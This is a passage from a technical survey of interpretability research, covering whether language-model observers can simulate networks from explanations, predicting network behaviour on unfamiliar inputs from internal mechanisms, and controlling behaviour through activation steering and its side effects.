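Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such knowledge differently and didn't find it. They trained each of two small language models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour and the other model's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Both results could be right, because the first experiment tested explanations that models wrote without special training, while the second tested yes/no predictions after training.

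Explanations can also come from tools that translate a network's activations into words. Karvonen and colleagues let an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, use three such tools to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and observers from two other companies did no better. One tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included the claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

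### When language models stand in for people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so most of these studies use language models as observers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated what such tests measure. They repeated and extended an earlier evaluation, ConSim, in which a language model predicts the outputs of a text classifier, a network that sorts texts into categories. Their six datasets included film reviews, news articles and short biographies, and their observers were four open models with at most 15 billion parameters.

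In the fullest version of the test, the observer reads a description of the task, 20 example texts with the classifier's outputs, and an explanation of those outputs. It then predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts that come without explanations. The explanations Poché and colleagues tried were concepts from the classifier's activations, scores for how much each word contributed to an output, and written justifications from a language model. They selected the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. An observer that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would therefore score about 0.5.

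One baseline prompt contained only the task description and the class names. The observer had no information about this classifier, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, even an observer that matches all of the classifier's correct outputs has to match 40% of its mistakes, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably some texts mislead both models in the same way. This qualifies the earlier point about mistakes, since a network's mistake is only informative if the observer would not have made it too.

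Explanations did little to improve the observers' predictions. For three of the four observers, adding concepts to a prompt typically raised the score by one to three points, and the other explanations helped less or not at all. Most explanations lowered the score of the fourth observer, Llama 3.1 8B. Observers made the same predictions under different types of prompt 77% to 90% of the time.

On IMDB film reviews, observers given only the class names agreed with the correct labels more than 90% of the time, but with the classifier only about half the time. This was the clearest sign that they were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Explicitly telling an observer to reproduce that output, even when the observer disagreed with it, generally made the scores worse.

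The content of the explanation seemed to matter surprisingly little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method's main concept for the class was a set of words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which it listed as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712 on average.

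Poché and colleagues propose that the observers rely mainly on what they already know about the task. They note that this doesn't prove the observers ignore explanations, and the explanations may have contained little of use. In support of their proposal, explanations made the clearest difference on the hard task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the observers' own knowledge was less help.

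To prevent this shortcut, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so the observer has to work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a made-up explanation that names the class. For example, the concept given for "Class_0" might be "surgeon". The observer can learn from this what the label means and then classify the texts by itself, but it learns nothing about how the classifier decides.

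With the labels hidden, this empty explanation scored on average 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it made almost no difference. Hiding the names inside the explanations too wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms also reveal the labels. Real concepts such as "teeth" may score well partly for the same reason.

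Poché and colleagues recommend including extra examples of the classifier's mistakes, adding a baseline that leaks the labels, and choosing new or difficult tasks that observers can't solve from their training. They also recommend using several observers, preferably capable ones, and reporting the results for each. Finally, they recommend repeating the experiment enough times to get stable estimates and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

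Their observers were small and didn't reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the best current models. A more capable observer might make better use of an explanation, but it would also solve more tasks without one. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest observers gained about 5 points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12.

### What a sound test would need

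An observer can pass a simulatability test by solving the task, while knowing nothing about the network. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without an explanation only partly corrects for this, because an explanation can also raise the score by helping the observer solve the task. It can even raise the score by correcting a bias in the observer's predictions. One of Mayne and colleagues' observers predicted a change of answer on 39% of the inputs where the model's answer stayed the same, but on 20% when given explanations.

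A sound test therefore needs inputs on which the network does something the observer wouldn't expect. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained language models to write reasoning that makes their behaviour easier to predict. In one of two settings, another model generated altered questions, and Hase and Potts kept only those on which the network and the observer disagreed about the correct answer. Training improved the observer's accuracy by 2 points in this setting. It improved results by 35 points in the easier setting, where the observer only had to detect whether a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, changed the answer.

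Selecting for disagreement can be exploited when there are only two possible answers, because an observer that worked out the selection rule could predict the opposite of whatever it believed. Karvonen and colleagues' design is harder to exploit in this way. They mix edits that changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points with plausible edits that changed it by at most 15, so an observer can't succeed by always expecting a change.

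The test also needs a control explanation that contains no special information about the network, such as a label leak or another model's explanation of the same answer. If the real explanation improves the observer's predictions no more than the control does, the improvement isn't evidence that the observer has learned about this network in particular. Using another model's explanation as the control can be too strict, however. If the two networks decide in the same way, a true explanation of one is also true of the other, and it would get no credit.

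Observers must not be able to run the network on the altered input, because any prediction test is trivial without a limit on computation. Karvonen and colleagues also forbid interventions on the network's activations, since these could approximate the experiment whose result the observer must predict.

Testing whether people understand a network requires human observers. Hong and Roth found that a language model's yes/no predictions agreed with those of their human participants only about 60% of the time. A language model's success at prediction may still matter to someone who wants a program to monitor the network, but it is poor evidence of what a person would learn from the same explanation.

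Even an observer who passes a sound version of this test may know nothing about the mechanism. Someone who learns that parameter names mislead Gemma can predict its errors accurately without knowing which activations are involved. Other researchers try to predict behaviour from the network's internal features instead.

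## Prediction on unfamiliar inputs from the network's internals

A network's behavior is easy to predict when the new inputs resemble ones people have already studied. For example, Llama 3 8B, another of Meta's open language models, completes sentences like "John gave the drink to" with the right name 98% of the time when the prompt has the usual wording. Someone who knows only this figure about the model can predict a right answer every time and be correct 98% of the time. When Huang and colleagues reworded the prompt as a short story followed by a question, the model's accuracy fell to 71%, so the same prediction would be wrong 29% of the time.

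Inputs are familiar, or in-distribution, if they resemble those used for training or analysis, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if they differ from them systematically. Prediction is harder on unfamiliar inputs, but they can help distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on familiar ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that makes a model translate "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" then fit the data equally well, though only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a male nurse can test which is right, because the neuron should be active if it detects men and inactive if it detects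 doctors.

Lee and colleagues want interpretations to yield predictions in the scientific sense, meaning claims made in advance about what will happen under stated conditions. If such a prediction turns out wrong, it counts against the interpretation. In machine learning, the word "prediction" usually just means a model's output.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is still at work

Interchange interventions can confirm that a mechanism operates on the inputs researchers tested. Huang and colleagues asked whether looking for the same mechanism on a new input can reveal if the model's answer is correct. They tried this on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. Each task had two unfamiliar versions, which made the model less accurate but did not change the right way to solve the task.

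| Task | Accuracy on familiar version | Accuracy on unfamiliar versions |
|---|---|---|
| Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | 98% | Chinese names: 83%; reworded as a story and a question: 71% |
| Say whether a price lies between two bounds | 96% | different currency sign: 91%; typos: 80% |
| Complete a record with the country of a city | 90% | record in another language: 86%; different examples in the prompt: 78% |
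| Answer a multiple-choice exam question | 65% | options labelled "Alfa" to "Delta": 60%; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A": 55% |
| Follow an instruction not to recognise Harry Potter books | 97% | longer passages: 96%; reworded question: 92% |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research has confirmed and located in the model. For the name task, the algorithm has a variable that records whether the name that appears only once comes first or second. Take the new prompt "Alice and Bob were working at the station. Bob decided to give a ticket to", where the right answer is Alice and the variable should be "first". The method then works like this:

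1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations in the subspace that holds the variable.
2. Choose a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one in which Carol and Dan are at work and Carol gives something away. The answer is Dan, so the variable is "second".
3. Run the model on the familiar prompt, but overwrite the subspace with the activations from step 1. If they properly encode "first", the model should now answer "Carol".
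4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and count how often the model gives the expected answer.

With k familiar prompts b₁ to bₖ, the score for a new input x is

score(x) = (1/k) × Σ 1[N(bᵢ ← x) = A(bᵢ ← x)]

This is the formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with the source held fixed, so it scores the answer to a single input rather than the mechanism as a whole. The transplanted activations should produce the expected answer in any familiar prompt if the model has computed the variable cleanly, and less often if the unfamiliar wording has disrupted the computation. The expected position can come from the new prompt or from the model's own answer to it, so the method doesn't need an answer key.

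Value probing takes less computation because it makes no swaps. A researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value from the subspace. For a new input, the score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any value. If it gives "first" 97% and "second" 3%, the score is 0.97. A split of 55% and 45% scores only 0.55, which suggests that the model doesn't clearly represent either value and may answer incorrectly.

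Huang and colleagues evaluated these scores using AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Always predicting "correct" gives every answer the same score, which results in an AUC-ROC of 0.5.

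On the unfamiliar versions, counterfactual simulation did best in eight cases out of ten, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier baselines. One of those baselines was a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. On familiar price questions, the classifier scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, so anyone testing only on familiar inputs would have chosen the classifier. When the currency sign changed, the classifier fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. On the reworded name task, the classifier scored 0.444, worse than guessing.

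The model's own confidence also became less informative as the inputs got harder. In one variant of the city task, all the examples in the prompt came from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model got 89% of the answers right, and its confidence had an AUC-ROC of 0.903. With cities in Suriname, these figures fell to 72% and 0.693. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 in both cases.

The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. For the multiple-choice questions, the algorithm describes how the model selects an option but not how it works out a problem in law or algebra. With the misleading fifth option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81 and confidence 0.77. For the longer Harry Potter passages, confidence did better, scoring 0.93 to counterfactual simulation's 0.86. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

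These results give some support to the idea that causal validation helps with prediction. When Huang and colleagues compared candidate locations for a variable, those with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship broke down as IIA approached 1. Some locations in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is right. A mechanism can therefore pass the interchange test almost perfectly and still be of little use for predicting when the model will fail.

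Both methods need the network's activations on the input in question, so neither can predict behaviour without running the network. Counterfactual simulation needs about k times as much computation as producing the answer, so it would fail any test that requires a prediction to take less computation than a full run. It does indicate whether the answer is likely to be correct, which the run alone doesn't. This could be very useful to someone who monitors a deployed model, but it is closer to detecting a fault than to knowing in advance what the model will do.

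### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a network would treat a new kind of input by examining the network only on familiar ones. They trained 270 small Transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets.

Two rules fit the training data. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n.

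- The counting rule accepts a string if it has equally many of each, so o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never get ahead of opening ones, so o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `((()`. They differ on `())(`. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because two of its first three brackets are closing ones. Li and colleagues kept all strings that only the counting rule accepts out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as the unfamiliar test. A network accepts all of these if it follows the counting rule and none if it follows the nesting rule.

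Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they behaved very differently on unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six networks accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18, all with a single layer, unexpectedly accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept half of those that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

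To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention. A Transformer's attention heads determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the positions before it. These networks classify each string at a marker after the last bracket, so the relevant attention is from that marker to the brackets. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. Some heads give every violation more attention than any other position, or give every violation less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions.

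Nearly all of the hierarchical heads belonged to two types. Violation-detecting heads always put more attention on violations. Sign-matching heads, which were much more common, do so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, as in `()))`. Otherwise, as in `)(((`, they put more attention on the other positions.

The forecast is that a network with a hierarchical head of either type will follow the nesting rule. A network counts as nesting if it rejects more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those forecast to nest did so, and the forecast identified 68% of all the nesting networks. This result is better than one might expect from attention, which Lee and colleagues rate as failing all three of their scientific standards, including predictiveness.

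The head rule forecast less accurately than a predictor based only on three design settings: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small. On networks held out from the analysis, the head rule had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 and the design-based predictor had 0.95. But when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the predictor's training data, its score was 0.54, close to chance, and the head rule's was 0.73. Attention patterns are therefore most useful when there are no earlier results for networks of the same design.

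The prediction also worked without a readable concept. Li and colleagues trained another program on general attention statistics, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string. None of these statistics refers to nesting, but the program scored 0.88 and 0.75 in the same two tests, about as well as the rule people had devised.

Unlike counterfactual simulation, this method predicts how a network will tend to treat unfamiliar inputs before it has processed any of them, but it doesn't predict individual answers. Only three networks rejected every unfamiliar string, so a correct prediction of "nesting" still leaves some exceptions unexplained.

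### Removing the patterns that made the prediction

If the heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make a network follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. This made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less closely, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. The sign-matching pattern therefore predicted the rule even though it worked against it. Replacing each pattern with its average gave the same result, and ablating one head at a time gave weaker effects in the same directions.

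Heads don't always behave the same way on both kinds of data, which weakens this result. A quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. When they classify heads by what they do on familiar strings, which is all that the forecast uses, ablation tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The heads whose signs were used for the forecast therefore overlap with the heads that suppressed the rule, but the two groups are not the same.

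The ablations also showed that causal tests run only on familiar inputs can miss a component's importance on unfamiliar ones. Ablating these attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and across networks the correlation between the effects on familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but fail on unusual ones. If so, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the component has no role. The same caution applies to the carry signal in Llama 3.1 8B, whose removal barely affected ordinary two-digit additions.

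A second experiment used 79 larger Transformers that turn English statements into questions. The model must move an auxiliary verb to the front, as when "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In every training sentence, the main clause's auxiliary comes first, so a network could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's. On the unfamiliar sentences, the two rules give different questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

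Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head on familiar sentences, and these 59 were more likely to move the main auxiliary on unfamiliar ones. Predictions based on these heads had an AUC-ROC of 0.76 on held-out networks. Ablating the heads changed how often the networks moved the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 still answered every familiar sentence correctly.

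This is cleaner evidence that a pattern can have predictive value without causal support, because the pattern used for the prediction is the one Li and colleagues ablated. But it is less clear that anyone understood the pattern beforehand. On familiar sentences, a head that tracks the main auxiliary looks exactly like a head that tracks the first auxiliary, just as the neuron for doctors looks like the neuron for men. Only the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences shows which description fits better. Someone with a single network and no unfamiliar data could have read the same pattern as a sign of the opposite rule.

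Li and colleagues describe the gap they found in the bracket networks as "a proof of existence". They don't claim that predictive patterns usually lack a causal role.

### Whether the two experiments clash

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. As a general claim, this conflicts with the results on brackets and English questions, mostly because the two experiments test different things.

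Huang and colleagues study one network and ask which of its answers are correct. A feature is useful for this only if it varies with whether the computation succeeds. A feature the network doesn't use may be correlated with success on familiar inputs, but that correlation can break when the inputs change. This would explain why the classifier at the end of the prompt did so well on ordinary price questions and so badly with a new currency sign.

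Li and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and ask which of many networks follow a certain rule. In this setting, a feature can help predict a network's behaviour because both have the same origin. They suggest that sign-matching heads might be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or might support the rule on familiar strings and malfunction on others. In the first case, we can use the head to infer how training turned out even if it contributes nothing to the answer. They compare this with genetics, where studies have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers, a link that can be useful even if the hair has no effect on the drug.

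A correlation of this kind holds only for some population of networks, and it is often unclear which one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no settled principles for deciding when a finding about one model should apply to another. As a test case, he tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or word fragment) in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads emerged at around the same stage of training in all the models, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position within the network varied much more. A claim about when these heads develop would therefore apply to other models more reliably than a claim about where they are.

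The bracket networks show the same dependence on the population. The head rule's score dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 when the test networks had unfamiliar design settings, although they were otherwise the same kind of network doing the same task. A large language model may have no comparable population, since nobody trains hundreds of copies of it to see how they differ. Causal evidence seems more valuable in that situation because it comes from the network being studied. However, a causal role measured on familiar inputs may not persist on others.

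### Image classifiers and olympiad problems

Two projects from 2026 apply these ideas beyond small synthetic tasks. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared 48 image classifiers that differed in architecture and training method. One of their datasets contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained each classifier on three styles and tried to predict its accuracy on the fourth.

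Their score compares the circuits that a classifier uses in different styles. If it recognises dogs in photographs and dogs in paintings with similar circuits, that raises the score. If its circuit for dogs resembles its circuit for horses, that lowers it. With S standing for the similarity of two circuits on a scale from 0 to 1, and c for the number of classes, the score for a pair of styles is

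score = (1/c) × Σ S(i, i) − (1/(c(c − 1))) × Σ S(i, j)

The first sum compares each class with itself across the two styles, and the second compares each class i with every other class j. Suppose two classes have same-class similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues average the score over pairs of training styles, so they need no images in the fourth style.

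The ranking of classifiers by circuit score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the fourth style. The correlation was 0.73 when they were ranked by accuracy on held-back images in the training styles, and 0.58 for the best of three standard measures of activation similarity. On datasets with 65 and 345 classes, the correlations for the circuit score were 0.82 and 0.79.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with enough styles to sample from, the score ranks classifiers correctly, provided that more accurate classifiers have more stable circuits on average. They tested this assumption on their 48 classifiers but did not prove it. They also didn't include a baseline that uses only how each classifier was designed and trained. For bracket networks with familiar design settings, such a baseline predicted the rule better than attention patterns did. The omission matters because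 classifiers with the same training method tended to cluster together. However, the score still ranked different architectures well when the training method was the same, so the clusters can't explain all of its success.

The second project, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, is a competition on mathematical reasoning. Contestants receive an olympiad-level problem, a language model that has solved it, and a type of alteration, such as new side lengths for a triangle. Their program must predict from the model's internals whether the model will still solve the problem after such an alteration. The organisers label a solution fragile if the model fails on most of the altered versions. The competition combines the questions from the two earlier experiments, since both the models and the problems vary, and the program predicts performance on inputs other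 than the one the model has just solved.

The organisers' baselines suggest the task is difficult. On a sample of problems solved by an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning reached 69%. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 points between rounds of testing, so the classifier's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

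The rules may let contestants succeed without interpreting anything. They allow any statistic about the model's outputs as well as its internals, and each submission gets up to an hour per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors. A program could apparently use that hour to write altered versions of the problem and test whether the model still solves them.

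## Control: changing behaviour by intervening inside the network

A pattern inside a network can predict its behaviour without helping to produce it, as Li and colleagues found when they removed attention patterns from their networks. Someone who wants to change the behaviour has to know what produces it. The philosopher James Woodward applies this idea to explanation in general. He says an explanation must correctly describe what would happen to the outcome if somebody manipulated the factors it cites, even if nobody can actually manipulate them. Hitchcock and Woodward describe this as answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

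A barometer reading predicts a storm, but turning the needle by hand doesn't bring one on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example, and adds another to show that not every manipulation is a fair test. If patients recover after taking a useless drug because being treated encourages them, the experimenter has manipulated the drug and recovery has followed, yet the drug did nothing. Woodward therefore sets four conditions on an intervention I that tests whether X causes Y:

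- I alone determines the value of X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

If Y changes under such an intervention, X is a cause of Y. A generalisation about X and Y is explanatory if it describes how Y changes with X and still holds when someone intervenes. Woodward calls this second property invariance, and a generalisation can have it without being a law of nature.

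In a neural network, X is an internal value, Y is the output and I is the researcher's edit. The third condition is easy to meet, because the researcher can choose the edit without looking at the input. The second and fourth are harder to meet, because the same activations carry many kinds of information. An edit meant to change the sentiment of a text may also change its topic, and the output may then change because of the topic rather than the sentiment.

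### What the control test requires

Almost any large edit changes a network's behaviour somehow. A control test is only informative if the researcher commits to four things before the experiment:

- the change in behaviour to be produced
- the intervention, with a limit on its size and on where it acts
- a side-effect budget, which is the largest acceptable loss on everything else
- a prediction of how the result will depend on the input and on the strength of the intervention

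For example, a researcher might commit to raising a model's average politeness from 2 to 3 on a four-point scale by adding one vector at one layer, without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy on exam questions. The researcher would also say which prompts the vector won't work on. Gurushankar and Grover's definition also restricts interventions, but it does so by limiting how many are allowed.

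Prompting and retraining can both make a model more polite without anyone knowing how the network represents politeness. Prompting changes the input, and it works because the model was trained to follow instructions. Retraining changes the weights, and a program computes the changes from examples.

Steering resembles retraining in that a program can derive a steering vector from examples, so a researcher can steer a network without any idea of the mechanism. The prediction is therefore the part of the test most directly relevant to understanding.

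### How activation steering works

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers, one list for each token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe this list, the residual stream, as the main channel through which the layers communicate. Since the layers communicate by addition, a researcher can intervene by adding something too. To make a model more polite, the researcher would:

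1. Collect some polite texts and some rude ones.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual stream, h, at one layer.
3. Average h over each group and subtract, which gives the steering vector v = mean(h, polite) − mean(h, rude).
4. Replace h with h + αv at that layer while the model answers a new prompt.

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Zero leaves the model unchanged, larger positive values push it further towards politeness, and negative values push it towards rudeness. Averaging cancels out accidental differences between the texts but not systematic ones. If the polite texts are also longer, v will partly represent length.

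The ten-weight network introduced earlier illustrates the procedure. Let h be its two activations after it has read the first number. The average h is (2, 0) for first numbers of 1.5 and 2.5, and (1, 0) for first numbers of 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector for "larger first number", v = (1, 0). The network stores the first number as the difference between the two activations, so adding αv to h should make the network behave as if that number were larger by α.

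On the input (0.3, 1.1), the network normally reports that the first number is smaller. With α = 1, the activations become (1.3, 0) and the logits are −0.2 and 0.2, so the network reports that the second is smaller. On (0.3, 2), the same steering leaves the answer unchanged, because 1.3 is still less than 2. We can predict that steering will switch the answer from first to second exactly when the second number is larger by less than α.

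Nobody can work out the effect on a language model this way. Researchers usually choose the layer by rule of thumb, often one in the middle, and find α by trying many values.

### When steering works and whether anyone can tell beforehand

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small language models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million responses. Another model judged whether each response expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. When the target concept is "response contains emojis", a response without any is under-steered, and one that turns into a string of emojis is over-steered.

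As α rises, under-steering becomes rarer and over-steering more common, so success first increases and then falls. Across all strengths, 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and how Fan and colleagues obtained the vector. These figures include many values of α that were clearly too low or too high, so they understate what careful tuning can achieve. But the best range of α differed greatly between concepts, and some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range. When Fan and colleagues took v from the weights of a trained classifier instead of a difference of averages, two of the models needed an α about 20 times larger.

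They then trained a program to predict whether a response would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. It compared the activations with and without the vector over the first few tokens of the response. For concepts it had not seen in training, its macro-F1 was about 0.72 with difference-of-averages vectors. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three outcomes, and is 1 for a perfect predictor.) The program recognised about 90% of over-steered responses but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. Even so, searching for α with its predictions found a working value almost as often as an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as much text.

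This shortcut is useful, but the program needs observations of the model being steered. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, makes the prediction before intervening. The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to find the token that scores highest there. A layer's score is the share of prompts on which that token is the correct answer.

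Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two classes of answer, in five models. The ranking of concepts by their best lens score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with their ranking by how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer. For continents, the lens reached about 70% and steering raised the probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the lens stayed below 5% and steering typically moved the probability by less than 0.01. The lens score was a much less reliable predictor when tasks differed in format and number of answers. Across five such tasks, the correlation was only 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the answers were single tokens, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for something like politeness.

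Billa's explanation is that the output step is roughly linear. If C stands for that step and d for the vector added,

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering towards "Paris" therefore works when C(d) favours "Paris". This is a good reason to expect the forecasts to hold, but it also means we learn less about mechanisms from the successes. Adding such a vector near the end of the network is close to raising the score of "Paris" directly, which would work however the model reached its original answer.

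A concept can be present at a layer where steering fails. At layer 15 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could recover more than 70% of the answers in each of five tasks. The logit lens recovered none, and steering at that layer had no effect.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. The study steered saved copies of a model from successive stages of training. A vector for anger had almost no effect until about 68% of the way through training, then quickly became effective. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust became effective later still, and gave inconclusive results even at the end. Yet the model could already write angrily when prompted, before the anger vector worked, so a failed control test is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

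### What steering does to everything else

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured side effects with multiple-choice exam questions. They asked two Llama models 171 questions from 57 subjects while trying to make the answers show one of 14 behaviours, such as humour, conciseness or empathy. They compared a plain instruction in the prompt with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request into edits to the model's activations. A language model rated each response for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

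| Model and method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

Auto Steer's side effects here would exceed any reasonable limit. They also differed greatly between requests, which the averages don't show. On the smaller model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 61%, while steering towards humour reduced it to 32%.

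Sprejer and colleagues conclude, fairly, that prompting strikes the best balance. But prompting preserved accuracy partly because it had very little effect, especially on the larger model. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect formatting problems more than lost knowledge, because a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. They also tested only one tool, at the strengths it set automatically, so weaker edits might have done less damage.

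The trade-off between control and coherence is well established. According to Sprejer and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues proposed in 2024 to judge interpretability methods by intervention, measuring how often an edit has the intended effect and how much it reduces coherence. Results were inconsistent across features and models, and methods based on the logit lens outperformed more elaborate methods at simple edits.

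Side effects also depend on where the researcher intervenes. Billa divided the gain in the target answer's probability by the disturbance to the model's output on 50 unrelated prompts. For arithmetic in Gemma 2 2B, this ratio was 0.84 at the layer selected using the logit lens and 0.09 at the middle layer. A researcher who knows where a concept becomes available to the output can therefore get more control for the same disturbance.

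### Broad tendencies and exact words

The precision of the target matters as well. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, specified behaviours at three levels. The first level says what to express, such as enthusiasm. The second says how, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the third names an exact marker, such as the word "hooray". They scored responses from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, then combined the three scores. These are the combined scores for sentiment in Gemma 2 9B:

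| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Difference of averages | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Vector trained to steer | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Prompting without examples | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |

The trained vector was as good as prompting for broad enthusiasm, but the simple vector was almost useless for an exact word. The other models and behaviours showed much the same decline. Fan and colleagues also had the least success with surface features such as capital letters and emojis.

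This may be because a steering vector applies the same push at every token. That suits a tone, which runs through the whole response, but "hooray" has to appear once, in a suitable place. Whatever the reason, making a model more enthusiastic shows control over a tendency, but not necessarily over any particular sentence.

### Comparison with simple baselines

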